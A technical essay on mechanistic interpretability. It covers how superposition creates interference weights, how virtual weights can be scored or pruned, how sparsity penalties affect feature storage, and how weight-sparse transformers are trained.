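The entry $U_{ij}$ is the dot product of the directions of features $i$ and $j$, and determines how strongly input $j$ affects output $i$ before the ReLU. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, treat this model as a very simple circuit that copies every feature, represented in too few dimensions. The ideal $U$ would be the identity matrix, which for 100 features has 100 ones and 9,900 zeros, or 99% sparsity. A model with only 20 dimensions cannot get close to this matrix.

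### The rank bound

The toy model's output depends on its input only through $m = 20$ numbers, so $U$ has rank at most 20, whereas the identity for $n = 100$ features has rank 100. Because $U$ is symmetric, it has at most $m$ nonzero eigenvalues $\lambda_k$. Their sum equals the sum of $U$'s diagonal entries, and the sum of their squares equals the sum of the squares of all its entries.

Suppose every feature direction has length 1. Each diagonal entry is then 1, so the eigenvalues add up to $n$. For a fixed sum, the squares add up to the least when all $m$ eigenvalues are equal, at $n/m$ each. Therefore

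$$\sum_{i,j} U_{ij}^2 = \sum_k \lambda_k^2 \;\ge\; m\left(\frac nm\right)^2 = \frac{n^2}{m}$$

The diagonal accounts for $n$ of this total, which leaves

$$\sum_{i\neq j} U_{ij}^2 \;\ge\; \frac{n^2}{m} - n = \frac{n(n-m)}{m}$$

For 100 features in 20 dimensions, the right-hand side is 400. The 9,900 off-diagonal entries therefore have a root-mean-square value of at least $\sqrt{400/9900} \approx 0.20$, although each should ideally be zero. As the number of features grows, this bound approaches $1/\sqrt m$, which is 0.22 here. Adding features therefore hardly changes the typical size of the unwanted weights, but their number grows with the square of the number of features.

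The bound applies to the total, so individual unwanted weights can still be zero. But no dot product of two unit-length directions exceeds 1 in size, so at least 400 of the unwanted weights must be nonzero. The network could reach that minimum by giving the features 20 perpendicular directions, with five features on each. $U$ would then be 95% sparse, but the network couldn't distinguish the five features in a group. Making the false connections weaker requires more of them. If no two features overlap by more than 0.3, for example, at least $400/0.09 \approx 4{,}400$ of the unwanted weights must be nonzero.

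Using different directions for reading and writing doesn't help much. Shi and colleagues show that if the feature directions are spread evenly through the space, the best separate set of reading directions reduces the total squared difference between the virtual weights and the identity from 400 to 80. But this set divides every virtual weight by five, so each feature's weight to its own output falls from 1 to 0.2, the typical unwanted weight falls from 0.20 to 0.04, and the ratio between them stays the same. The ReLU and a negative bias can stop much of the interference from reaching the outputs, as in the previous section, but anyone trying to read the circuit still sees the unwanted weights.

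### Weight superposition

Most circuits do more than copy features. In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), Chris Olah considered two layers that both have superposition and asked what happens to the weights between them. Let $a_j$ be the direction of feature $j$ in the first layer, $b_i$ the direction of feature $i$ in the second, and $W^*_{ij}$ the ideal weight from $j$ to $i$. If the actual matrix $W$ is the sum of all the ideal connections, each written in terms of the shared directions, then

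$$W = \sum_{i,j} W^*_{ij}\, b_i a_j^\top, \qquad b_k^\top W a_l = \sum_{i,j} W^*_{ij}\,(b_k\cdot b_i)(a_j\cdot a_l)$$

The second expression is the virtual weight from feature $l$ to feature $k$. For unit-length directions, it contains the ideal weight $W^*_{kl}$ and a share of every other ideal weight, scaled by how much that weight's input feature overlaps with $l$ and its output feature with $k$. The note calls this weight superposition.

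For example, suppose a window feature should excite a car feature with weight 1, and an unrelated whisker feature's direction overlaps with the window feature's by 0.2. The whisker feature then gets a virtual weight of 0.2 to the car feature. If a truck feature's direction overlaps with the car feature's by 0.2, the whisker feature also gets a virtual weight of 0.04 to the truck feature, where the ideal weight is zero. Interference is therefore strongest between connections that start or end at the same feature.

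The formula assumes that ideal weights add up, which Olah and his co-authors later came to doubt. In their counterexample, two features share one dimension in opposite directions, and both must be doubled. A single weight of 2 doubles both, but the formula adds the two ideal weights and gives 4. In such cases the actual weight is closer to the maximum of the ideal weights than to their sum. This is a problem for any method that uses standard techniques for unmixing sums to recover a sparse $W^*$ from $W$.

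### Two definitions of interference weights

Olah and colleagues propose two definitions. The difference definition compares each virtual weight with its ideal value:

$$U_{ij} = U^{\text{ideal}}_{ij} + U^{\text{interference}}_{ij}$$

The ablation definition looks at the change in the loss $L$ from setting one virtual weight to zero:

$$\Delta L(U_{ij}) = L(\text{with } U_{ij} = 0) - L(\text{unchanged})$$

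If $\Delta L$ is positive, the weight was helping and counts as real. Otherwise it is interference.

The definitions can give different results. If a virtual weight is 0.8 and its ideal value is 1, its interference is −0.2 under the difference definition, while the ablation definition counts the whole weight as real because removing it would raise the loss. The difference definition is also hard to apply outside toy models, where nobody knows the ideal weights. One could write out all the virtual weights of a real network and continue training them directly, which might remove the interference. But training might also change the features or add connections that the original network had no room for. The ablation definition doesn't require knowing the ideal weights, but it does require a separate test for every pair of features. With 10 million features, that is 100 trillion tests.

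### Real and interference weights in toy models

Olah and colleagues trained the copying model with 100 features, 20 dimensions and a feature density of 0.02. They trained it again from a different random seed and plotted each virtual weight in the first network against the same weight in the second. The real weights were clearly positive in both. The interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other, as expected if they depend on how each network happened to arrange its features. With longer training, the real weights agreed perfectly, while the interference weights became more regular but still didn't agree.

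An earlier comparison of two small language models produced a similar plot for the weights between features and predicted words. This suggests that language models have interference weights too, but the evidence is only a resemblance between plots, and Olah and colleagues stopped training early because that made the resemblance closer.

In the copying model, the real weights are large enough to stand out. In the language model they often weren't. For a feature that responds to base64 (a way of encoding data as text), the sizes of plausible and implausible weights overlapped. Olah and colleagues therefore built a second toy model that imitates a less trivial circuit:

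$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ax + v), \qquad y' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{up}}W_{\text{down}}\,x + b)$$

Here $y$ is the target, $y'$ is the network's output, and every entry of $v$ is −0.1. The matrix $A$ connects 128 input features to 128 outputs. It consists of eight separate blocks of 16 features. Within each block, only a tenth of the weights are nonzero, with random values between 0 and 1, so about 205 of the matrix's 16,384 entries are nonzero, a sparsity of almost 99%. The network has to approximate $A$ with $U = W_{\text{up}}W_{\text{down}}$, which passes through only 16 dimensions.

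The real and interference weights now overlapped heavily in size, so no size threshold could separate them. This proves that a network can behave like a truly sparse circuit even when its virtual weights don't reveal which connections belong to the circuit. It is weaker evidence of how common the problem is, because Olah and colleagues searched for settings that would produce it, and the pattern didn't persist when they trained to convergence. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the pattern reliably across learning rates and starting weights, but only with $W_{\text{down}}$ frozen. Training therefore couldn't change how the input features were arranged, which probably left the network with more interference than it would otherwise have had.

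### Cheap scores

Since testing every weight in a large model takes too much computation, Olah and colleagues compared four scores that can be computed from just the virtual weights and activation statistics. The table gives Arora and colleagues' formulas with the notation changed, where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data.

| Score | Formula | A weight ranks high if |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual weight | $U_{ij}$ | it is large |
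| Expected attribution | $U_{ij}\,\mathbb{E}[x_j \text{ if } y'_i > 0, \text{ else } 0]$ | it contributes a lot, on average, to an active output |
| Target-weighted attribution | $U_{ij}\,\mathbb{E}[x_j y'_i]\,/\,\mathbb{E}[y'_i]$ | it contributes a lot when the output is strong |
| Frequency | share of inputs with $x_j > 0$ and $y'_i > 0$ | its two features are often active together |

Olah and colleagues counted a weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. The scores looked considerably more promising when judged by how much of the real weights' total benefit they captured, instead of by how many real weights they found. The most important real weights are apparently easier to identify than the rest.

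Arora and colleagues did much better by learning the scores. At each training step, their method picks a random number of weights to keep, softly masks the others according to the current scores, and adjusts the scores to lower the loss. Unlike $\Delta L$, the resulting ranking accounts for how weights interact when many are removed together. At its best, the masked network had a lower loss than the original, so interference was measurably raising the toy model's loss and the method could remove it. Learning a score for every weight is easy with 16,384 virtual weights but would be impractical with 100 trillion.

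### Whether interference is only noise

Olah and colleagues regard interference weights as essentially noise and think alignment research can probably ignore them, though they are not fully convinced. However, interference between correlated features can be useful, as in the network trained on word occurrences. Prieto and colleagues show that all the interference in a network with $m$ dimensions can be useful if the features vary in no more than $m$ independent ways. Under the ablation definition, the weights between such features would count as real.

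Interference may also be less random than the two-seed plot suggests. In the small language models Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small, *Signal in the Noise* identifies pairs of features that seem unrelated in meaning but interfere with each other. Some of these interference patterns occur in both models, and interventions based on the shared patterns also worked on other models. The features may be more related than they look, or models trained on similar text may arrange their features in similar ways.

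Another problem is that $\Delta L$ depends on the data. When Olah and colleagues trained a toy model on two sets of features that were never active at the same time, some weights between the sets were very large and negative. These weights do no harm on the training data, but an unusual input could activate both ends of the connection. Interference weights are a suspected cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. Ignoring these weights therefore seems safer when explaining a network's ordinary behaviour than when predicting its behaviour under attack.

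### Virtual weights in a one-layer transformer

Turner, Wu and Batson applied the ablation definition to a small language model in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026). The model is a one-layer transformer with a 256-dimensional residual stream, four attention heads and 2.9 million parameters, trained on about 98 million tokens (word pieces) of English text and code. It has no normalisation layers, so each virtual weight is an exact product of matrices.

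Turner and colleagues used tokens and their positions as the inputs and the logits, or scores for possible next tokens, as the outputs. Because the MLP's neurons are likely to be polysemantic, they replaced the MLP with a transcoder, a wider layer trained to predict the MLP's output using few active features at a time. They kept the transcoder's remaining error as a separate correction. The expanded model has six groups of virtual weights, whose sizes depend on the number of possible tokens (4,096), positions (1,024) and transcoder features (4,096).

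| Connection | Virtual weights (millions) |
|---|---|
| Current token or position to logit | 21.0 |
| Current token or position to feature | 21.0 |
| Feature to logit | 16.8 |
| Earlier token or position to logit, through each head | 83.9 |
| Earlier token or position to feature, through each head | 83.9 |
| Pairs of tokens or positions, which set each head's attention | 104.9 |

The total is about 331 million, more than 100 times the number of parameters in the original model. The extra weights contain no new information, since the original model's matrices and the transcoder determine all of them. This also means that one can't delete a single virtual weight from the original transformer, because changing a parameter there would change many virtual weights at once.

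### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues measured two properties of a virtual weight. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. It estimates the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the predictions with and without the weight. For a weight $w$ that adds $sw$ to the logit of token $j$, where $s$ is the activation of the weight's source and $p_j$ the predicted probability of token $j$,

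$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac12\, w^2\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[s^2\, p_j(1-p_j)\bigr]$$

A large weight can therefore be ineffective if its target is never a plausible next token when its source is active. Suppose $w = 2$ and the source is active, with $s = 1$, on one token in 1,000. If the target has a probability of 0.2 on those tokens, the effectiveness is 0.00032. If the probability is one in a million, the effectiveness is 0.000000002.

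Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the weight is removed, the same quantity as $\Delta L$. For the same kind of weight, it is

$$\text{helpfulness} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\log\bigl(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\bigr) + sw\ \text{if } j \text{ is the correct next token}\bigr]$$

where the second term is zero if $j$ is not the correct token. For a positive weight, the first term is negative because removing the weight frees probability for the other tokens. Only the second term can make the weight helpful. A positive weight to a token that is never correct when the source is active is therefore always harmful.

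One such weight in the model is the largest virtual weight from the token "IN" directly to a logit. It goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN", because other paths through the model push "utions" back down. After "IN" in "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model correctly predicts "E". Ranking the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size moves "E" up to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often.

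If the virtual weights were trained directly, there would be no reason for a large weight from "IN" to "utions", so the narrow residual stream is the likely cause. This example is much stronger evidence than the earlier resemblance between plots. It also doesn't depend on whether the transcoder found the right features, because both ends of the connection are tokens.

The largest weights are sometimes informative. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, they connect to pieces of Chinese characters and are very helpful. For a feature that responds to word endings in French and other European languages, they connect to pieces of Arabic script and are ineffective or harmful. Another feature responds to line breaks, yet its largest positive inputs come from positions in the text and are nearly canceled by input from the attention heads. The feature distinguishes line breaks from other blank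 space through negative weights, which ranked near the top by effectiveness.

### How many virtual weights the model needs

In all six groups, the most effective weights were helpful, and the best were at least ten times as effective as any harmful weight in the same group. The least effective weights had almost no influence on the loss. Between these extremes, helpful and harmful weights were mixed, so effectiveness cannot identify all the interference.

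Turner and colleagues then removed virtual weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. Before any removal, the loss was 3.38 nats, the unit used when loss is computed with natural logarithms.

| Virtual weights removed | Virtual weights left | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.07 |

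Removing the smallest weights first did far worse at every level. Even after removing 85% of the weights, the expanded model has about 17 times as many weights as the original transformer has parameters. Removing 99% brought it down to roughly the original's size but made it perform much worse.

A better ranking would probably make little difference. Turner and colleagues measured how helpful 7,765 randomly chosen virtual weights were, testing each on a billion tokens. About 48% were helpful on average, 13% had no effect and the rest were harmful. Many of these effects were too small to distinguish from zero, but tens of percent of the sampled weights were clearly helpful. In the whole model, that would be tens of millions of weights, compared with 2.9 million original parameters.

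In the sample, just 2.4% of the weights accounted for 90% of the total benefit, and 13.6% for 99%. Keeping only that 2.4% would leave about 8 million weights, less than three times the number of original parameters. Nobody has tested such a model, because finding those weights would require measuring how much each of the 331 million weights helps. Removing many weights together may also have a different effect from the sum of their separate effects. In the same sample, the total harm from harmful weights was only about 8% of the total benefit from helpful ones, so the model has a great deal of interference, but it does fairly little harm.

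### What this implies about a hidden sparse network

If dense networks imitate larger sparse ones, removing the interference should reveal the sparse network. In this model it did not, at least with tokens and transcoder features as the units. Effectiveness also has no natural cutoff. For the weights from "IN" to the logits, it varies by ten orders of magnitude without separating into effective and ineffective groups. Any estimate of the hidden network's size therefore depends on the chosen cutoff, as does a count of near-zero weights in an ordinary matrix.

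The number of helpful weights probably overstates the size of the sparse network that the compressed network supposedly imitates, because some weights help only by correcting interference. For example, the paths that push "utions" down after "IN" improve the compressed network's predictions, but they would have nothing to correct if the direct weight were zero, so they are not part of the sparse network.

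Turner and colleagues mainly suspect that they used the wrong units. A network may be sparse in one basis and dense in another, as the rotated identity matrix showed. Suppose the model has learned that tokens that end a word precede tokens that begin one. A single weight between two suitable categories could express this rule. If each category contains 1,000 tokens, expressing it token by token takes a million virtual weights, all of them helpful. The transcoder also has some features with several meanings, and the attention heads probably combine several functions. Breaking the parameters into components would not avoid interference, since those components would still communicate through the residual stream.

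The experiment therefore shows that a trained transformer contains interference weights and that most of its virtual weights are dispensable, but it doesn't settle whether the model contains a hidden sparse network. Evidence for one would be a basis in which nearly all the weights are ineffective or harmful and the few others are enough to preserve the model's performance. Nobody has yet found such a basis, even for this one-layer model.

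## What a limit on nonzero weights does to superposition

Nobody has recovered a hidden sparse network from a densely trained one, so an obvious alternative is to train with few nonzero weights from the start. Whether this reduces superposition, and what the network loses as a result, depends on what happens to the features that would otherwise be in superposition. The two-feature toy model is small enough to work this out exactly.

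### A charge for each nonzero weight

Suppose two equally important features are each present 10% of the time. With one hidden unit, the loss is 0.0033 if the model stores them in opposite directions, 0.0308 if it stores only one, and 0.0617 if it stores neither. An L0 penalty adds $c$ to the loss for every nonzero weight. The toy model uses the same weights to write and read a feature, so each weight counts once.

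| Arrangement | Hidden units | Nonzero weights | Loss plus charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite directions on one unit | 1 | 2 | $0.0033 + 2c$ |
| One feature stored, one guessed | 1 | 1 | $0.0308 + c$ |
| Neither stored | 0 | 0 | $0.0617$ |
| Each feature on its own unit | 2 | 2 | $2c$ |
| Both features spread over two units | 2 | 4 | $4c$ |

With one hidden unit, only the first three arrangements are possible. Storing the second feature lowers the loss by 0.0275 but requires one more nonzero weight, so sharing the unit is best when the penalty per nonzero weight, $c$, is below 0.0275. Above that, the penalty ends superposition, but only by making the network drop one feature. Above 0.0308, the network drops the other too.

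With two hidden units, giving each feature its own unit is best at any penalty per nonzero weight below 0.0308. It beats sharing by 0.0033 whatever the penalty, because both arrangements have two nonzero weights. So the extra unit removes the superposition. A fixed limit of two nonzero weights has the same effect as a low penalty, allowing the features to share one unit or be stored separately on two. A network with sparse weights therefore needs extra width to keep its features without superposition. This trade-off also matters for transformers trained with almost all weights at zero.

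The features that a charge removes first are the ones most suited to sharing. For one hidden unit, the charge at which the second feature goes is

$$\frac p3 - \frac{7p^2}{12}$$

which falls from 0.0275 at a density of 0.1 to 0.0033 at 0.01. Rare features interfere less, but storing them also helps less often. Importance matters in the same way. At a density of 0.1, a feature a tenth as important as its partner goes at a charge of just 0.00125. A drop in measured superposition after training with sparse weights could therefore mean that the network has lost its rare features, and one has to check what it still represents.

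A penalty on each nonzero weight also changes which arrangements of features are worthwhile. Two hidden units can hold five features as a pentagon, but at most one of the five directions can lie on an axis, so the pentagon needs nine nonzero weights. Two opposite pairs on the axes need only four, but they hold only four features. Adding the fifth feature therefore requires five more nonzero weights, compared with one for each of the other four.

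### Why features line up with neurons

When there is enough width, a charge on weights decides how the features sit relative to the neurons. Take two features on the axes of two hidden units, and the same pair turned by 45 degrees:

$$W_{\text{aligned}} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{\text{turned}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

| Measure | Aligned | Turned by 45 degrees |
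|---|---|---|
| Nonzero weights (L0 norm) | 2 | 4 |
| Sum of absolute values (L1 norm) | 2 | 2.83 |
| Root of the sum of squares (L2 norm) | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The toy model reconstructs the features equally well whether they are aligned with the neuron axes or spread across neurons, because they are at right angles in both cases. Ordinary weight decay depends on the L2 norm, so it is also the same for both. L0 and L1 penalties are lower for the aligned arrangement, and the difference grows with the number of neurons. A direction of length 1 has an L1 norm of 1 and one nonzero weight if it lies on an axis, but an L1 norm of 10 and 100 nonzero weights if it is spread evenly over 100 neurons.

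L1 and L0 penalties act differently during training. At an angle $\theta$ between 0 and 45 degrees, the pair's L1 norm is $2(\cos\theta + \sin\theta)$, which falls steadily as the pair turns towards the axes. If nothing else in the loss depends on the angle, even a tiny L1 penalty will align the features with the axes. The pair has four nonzero weights at every angle except exact alignment, so an L0 penalty on its own provides no gradient towards alignment. Either penalty could also give meaning to the axes of the residual stream, which are otherwise arbitrary.

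Features can align with individual units and still be in superposition. For example, two features can share a single unit, one with a positive weight and the other with a negative weight. Both are perfectly aligned with the unit and each uses only one weight, but they still interfere with each other.

Spare width doesn't guarantee that training will separate such a pair, either. Suppose both features start on one unit in opposite directions while a second unit is idle. Turning one feature by a small angle $\varphi$ towards the idle unit reduces the interference only in proportion to $\varphi^2$, but raises the L1 norm in proportion to $\varphi$. Under an L0 penalty, even the smallest turn adds the full penalty for a third weight. Training can therefore get stuck with a shared unit, even though separate units would be better overall. Without a penalty, a slight disturbance would start the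 separation. This fits the experiments Shi and colleagues describe, where regularisation kept features on shared neurons despite spare width.

### Sparse weights in theories of shared computation

Storing features is the easiest case, because each feature needs only one weight. Computing new features takes more connections, and the theory of how shared neurons can do this often relies on sparse weights.

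Hänni and colleagues study a task they call universal AND. The input is a list of $m$ features, each either 0 or 1, with only a few equal to 1 at a time. The network must compute, for every pair of features, whether both are 1. One neuron can do this exactly for one pair, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ is 1 if both features are 1 and 0 otherwise. With one neuron per pair, 1,000 features require 499,500 neurons.

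Their alternative connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so the neuron becomes active when at least two features in its subset are present. To check whether both features in a particular pair are present, one averages all the neurons connected to both. Other features sometimes activate some of these neurons, but few features are present at once, so the average stays close to the right answer. To keep the error below $\varepsilon$, the number of neurons has to grow only as $(\log m)^8/\varepsilon^2$. This scaling is impressive for very large $m$ but useless at realistic sizes. Shi and colleagues point out that $(\log_2 m)^8$ is about 25 billion for a million features.

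In this construction, each feature connects to a given neuron with probability $(\log m)^2/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of neurons. At the required width, this probability is about $\varepsilon/(\log m)^2$. For a million features and an error of $\varepsilon = 0.1$, ignoring constants, only about 1 in 4,000 incoming weights is nonzero. Each neuron is still used for many pairs, and each pair uses many neurons, so very sparse weights are compatible with heavy superposition, at least in theory.

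The zeros disappear if the input features share dimensions. The layer must then read the features from their overlapping directions before combining them, so its actual weight matrix is the product of the sparse matrix and the matrix of reading directions. If the directions are spread over all the dimensions, nearly every entry of that product is nonzero. Hänni and colleagues also prove that a layer of random, normally distributed weights makes all the pairs readable, so this task doesn't require sparse weights.

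Adler and Shavit avoid part of this problem by giving the features sparse codes. Their simplest task is to rearrange $m$ features into a given order. Inputs and outputs both share neurons, and at most two features are present at once. Each feature gets a random set of about $\log m$ neurons. The layer estimates how strongly each input feature is present by averaging that feature's neurons, and passes the estimate to the neurons of the corresponding output feature. Biases and ReLUs then remove the small errors caused by overlapping sets. For ANDs of pairs where each input appears in only one pair, both inputs of a pair feed the same set of neurons, and a bias of −1 keeps those neurons inactive unless both inputs are present.

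The rearrangement task gives a concrete picture of how width produces zeros. Connecting one feature's 20 input neurons to its 20 output neurons takes 400 weights, so a million features use at most 400 million. With 20,000 neurons, the matrix has exactly 400 million weights, and an average of one feature passes through each of them. By chance, about 37% of the weights go unused. With 200,000 neurons and the same codes, 99% of the weights are zero, although the number of nonzero weights has not increased above 400 million. With a million neurons, each feature could have its own, and a million nonzero weights would be enough. (These figures leave out constant factors.)

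### The counting argument

The upper limit that Adler and Shavit prove, about $n^2/\log n$ features for $n$ neurons, comes from treating the weights as a description of the task. Suppose one architecture can carry out any rearrangement of $m$ features if given suitable weights. There are $m!$ rearrangements, and two different ones need different weights, because otherwise the network would do the same thing for both. The weights must therefore be able to take at least $m!$ different settings, which requires

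$$\log_2(m!) \approx m\log_2 m - 1.44\,m$$

bits. For a million features, this is 18.5 million bits. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, the number of weights must be at least of order $m\log m$, and a network made of a few square matrices needs at least of order $\sqrt{m\log m}$ neurons. The same orders apply to networks that compute $m$ ANDs of chosen pairs in a given order. The bounds still hold if the network may be wrong on a fixed share of inputs below one half, because one can find enough tasks whose answers differ on more than twice that share.

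For a million output features, with logarithms to base 2 and no constant factors, the sizes are as follows.

| Purpose | Neurons or dimensions | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Storing the features only | 20 | not applicable |
| Computing them, lower bound | 4,500 | 20 million |
| Computing them, Adler and Shavit's construction | 20,000 | 400 million |

Adler and Shavit conclude that the bound on parameters sets an explicit limit on how far one can sparsify or compress a model without losing abilities.

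That conclusion needs care because the bound concerns an architecture that must handle every possible task of a certain kind. It doesn't apply to a single task with a short description, such as moving every feature along by one position. Universal AND is also a single task, so Hänni and colleagues can compute about $m^2/2$ outputs with a width of order $\sqrt m$. According to Shi and colleagues, applying the bound to pruning would require showing that a real model's task and parameters meet these assumptions.

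### Is there room for zeros near the bound?

It is tempting to infer that a network close to the minimum number of neurons needs nearly all its weights and so can't contain many zeros. But the bound counts bits of information, and the position of a nonzero weight carries information too. Suppose a matrix has $N$ weights, a share $\rho$ of them is nonzero, and each nonzero value holds $b$ bits. Choosing the positions and the values gives at most about

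$$N\bigl[H(\rho) + b\rho\bigr], \qquad H(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits. If nonzero weights can only be +1 or −1, each weight of a dense matrix holds one bit. In a 90% sparse matrix, each nonzero weight accounts for 5.7 bits, most of them from its position.

The table applies this formula to the 18.5 million bits needed to rearrange a million features with a single square matrix. It compares weights that have only a sign with 16-bit weights.

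| Share of zeros | Minimum neurons, signs only | Nonzero weights, signs only | Minimum neurons, 16 bits | Nonzero weights, 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,300 | 18.5 million | 1,075 | 1.16 million |
| 90% | 5,700 | 3.2 million | 2,990 | 0.89 million |
| 99% | 14,300 | 2.0 million | 8,760 | 0.77 million |

If each nonzero weight stores only a sign, making 90% of the weights zero raises the minimum width by a third, so the inference fails. With 16-bit weights, the minimum width nearly triples, so the inference is closer to the truth. Its accuracy therefore depends on how much information a trained weight stores. In both cases, 99% sparsity requires several times the width, consistent with the two-feature example, and even then the number of nonzero weights cannot fall below a minimum.

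These minimum sizes come only from a counting argument, and nobody has shown that networks this small can do the task. The known construction uses 20,000 neurons, and well over half of its weights are nonzero.

### What trained toy networks do

Existing constructions show what is possible, but they don't show what training finds. In one case, training found something close to a sparse construction. In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained 50 neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 features with a density of 0.02. With the usual squared error, the network handled half of the features perfectly and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily, it handled all 100 about equally well.

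In the second network, each feature had large weights to only five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. The large weights averaged 0.34. The other incoming weights, about 89%, were small and negative, averaging −0.02. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim checked whether the choice of neurons identified a feature. For every pair of features with the same number of neurons, they moved one feature's activations onto the other's neurons. The network's strongest output was always the feature whose neurons received the activations. So most of a layer's weights can be close to zero while every neuron is shared. The change from dropping features to sharing neurons came from the loss function, without any penalty on the weights.

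In another case, training moved away from sparse weights. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks on universal AND with 100 input features, three of them present at a time, and usually 1,000 neurons. Every neuron had a substantial weight from every input. Typically about three quarters of these weights were near 0.1 and the rest near −0.25, in no apparent pattern. To compute the AND of a pair, the output layer adds the outputs of neurons whose two weights from that pair have the same sign and subtracts the outputs of those whose weights have opposite signs. The networks used this dense solution even when they had enough neurons to give each of the 4,950 pairs its own.

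Newgas gives two reasons. The first is that using more neurons for each pair averages out more of the interference. By an approximate calculation, the variance of the error falls as $1/d$ in the dense network, but only about as $1/\sqrt d$ in the sparse construction. At a given width, sparse weights would therefore make the answers less accurate if few features are present at once. The second reason is weight decay, which favours spreading a computation out. If 100 neurons all carry the same value, an output can read it with one weight of 1 or 100 weights of 0.01. The sum of squares is 1 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. An L1 penalty is the same for both, and only an L0 penalty favours the single weight.

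*Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* has the experiment closest to the claim that sparse weights need extra width. Its networks had 32 inputs in eight groups of four and had to detect whether all four inputs in at least one group were on. The method splits each neuron into two, divides the incoming weights between them, and deletes the smallest weights to offset the added outgoing weights. This doubles the width and keeps the number of nonzero weights the same.

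| Network | Neurons | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 8 | 78.7% |
| Split at random | 16 | 88.7% |
| Split with each group kept together | 16 | 99.4% |

A simplified calculation explains why splitting helps. Two groups can collide in a neuron only if it receives all eight of their inputs. If a neuron's inputs are divided randomly between two new neurons, each new neuron receives any given input with probability 1/2, so it receives all eight with probability 1/256. There are twice as many neurons, so the expected number of collisions falls by a factor of 128. But a random split also usually separates the four inputs of a single group, which may be why keeping groups together worked so much better.

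The placement of the zeros matters, as do width and the share of zeros, which rise together in this method. Networks with the same numbers of neurons and nonzero weights generally did worse if the new neurons' inputs were allowed to overlap. On image classification, splitting neurons at random worked about as well as trying to keep features together. In one test on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, a classifier with its 32 neurons split four ways matched a dense classifier with 1.2 times as many nonzero weights. The gains were largest in narrow networks, where interference was presumably worst.

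BitNet models restrict each weight to −1, 0 or 1, multiplied by a common scale. A small test used such weights to repeat one of Elhage and colleagues' experiments, with 20 features and five hidden units. The features began to share dimensions at slightly lower densities than in ordinary networks. At a density of 0.03, features in the BitNet version formed only opposite pairs, while those in the ordinary network overlapped with many strengths. With 400 features and 30 hidden units, however, the two kinds of network used almost the same number of dimensions per feature at most densities.

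This is very weak evidence about sparse weights, because the differences were small and may come from the coarse values instead of the zeros. In two dimensions, for example, three-valued weights allow only eight directions, 45 degrees apart, which include opposite pairs but no regular triangles or pentagons.

No published experiment seems to have added an L1 or L0 penalty on the weights to the standard toy model and measured superposition. Such an experiment would take little compute. It would need to vary the penalty and the width separately and count how many features the network still represents, because the two-feature example predicts that a penalty at fixed width reduces superposition mainly by dropping features.

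## Transformers trained with almost all weights at zero

Toy models can only suggest how sparse weights would affect a language model. Leo Gao, Achyuta Rajaram and four colleagues at OpenAI tested this directly in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, which was released in November 2025 and appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They trained transformers with as few as 1 nonzero weight in 1,000. They then searched each model for the connections behind each of 20 simple behaviours.

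A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few channels. A channel is one coordinate of the residual stream or of an attention head's vectors. Spreading a concept over many channels therefore uses up many of the model's few nonzero weights. A companion article, OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), reports a few dozen connections per neuron, compared with thousands in a dense model.

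### The training recipe

The models closely follow GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Most have eight layers and a residual stream with 2,048 channels, and they process at most 256 tokens at a time. They were trained on Python code written by versions of GPT-4. About 10 billion tokens were especially simple and repetitive code, and another 25 billion were closer to ordinary Python.

Gao and colleagues kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero after every update by the optimiser AdamW (Adam with weight decay), a method called top-k projection. Every matrix kept the same share of its weights, and the limit also covered biases and word vectors. Training began with a dense model, and the permitted number of nonzero weights fell linearly over the first half of training, or over the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. The finished models had between 0.9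 million and 14.8 million nonzero weights, out of totals of up to 1.9 billion.

Gao and colleagues had to cap the size of the gradients to keep training stable. They also had to raise the learning rate as the weights became sparser, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L_0}$, so a model with a quarter as many nonzero weights used twice the learning rate. Without this adjustment, gradually tightening the limit on nonzero weights brought no benefit. They also kept at least four nonzero weights in every neuron and attention channel so that fewer would become permanently inactive. This raised the loss, and they are not sure they would do it again, because it may have preserved neurons that serve no purpose.

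The sparse transformers also use a different normalisation step from GPT-2's. GPT-2 subtracts the average of all channels from each one, which would turn a zero into some other number. The replacement only divides by the overall size, so zeros stay at zero and the axes of the residual stream keep a special status.

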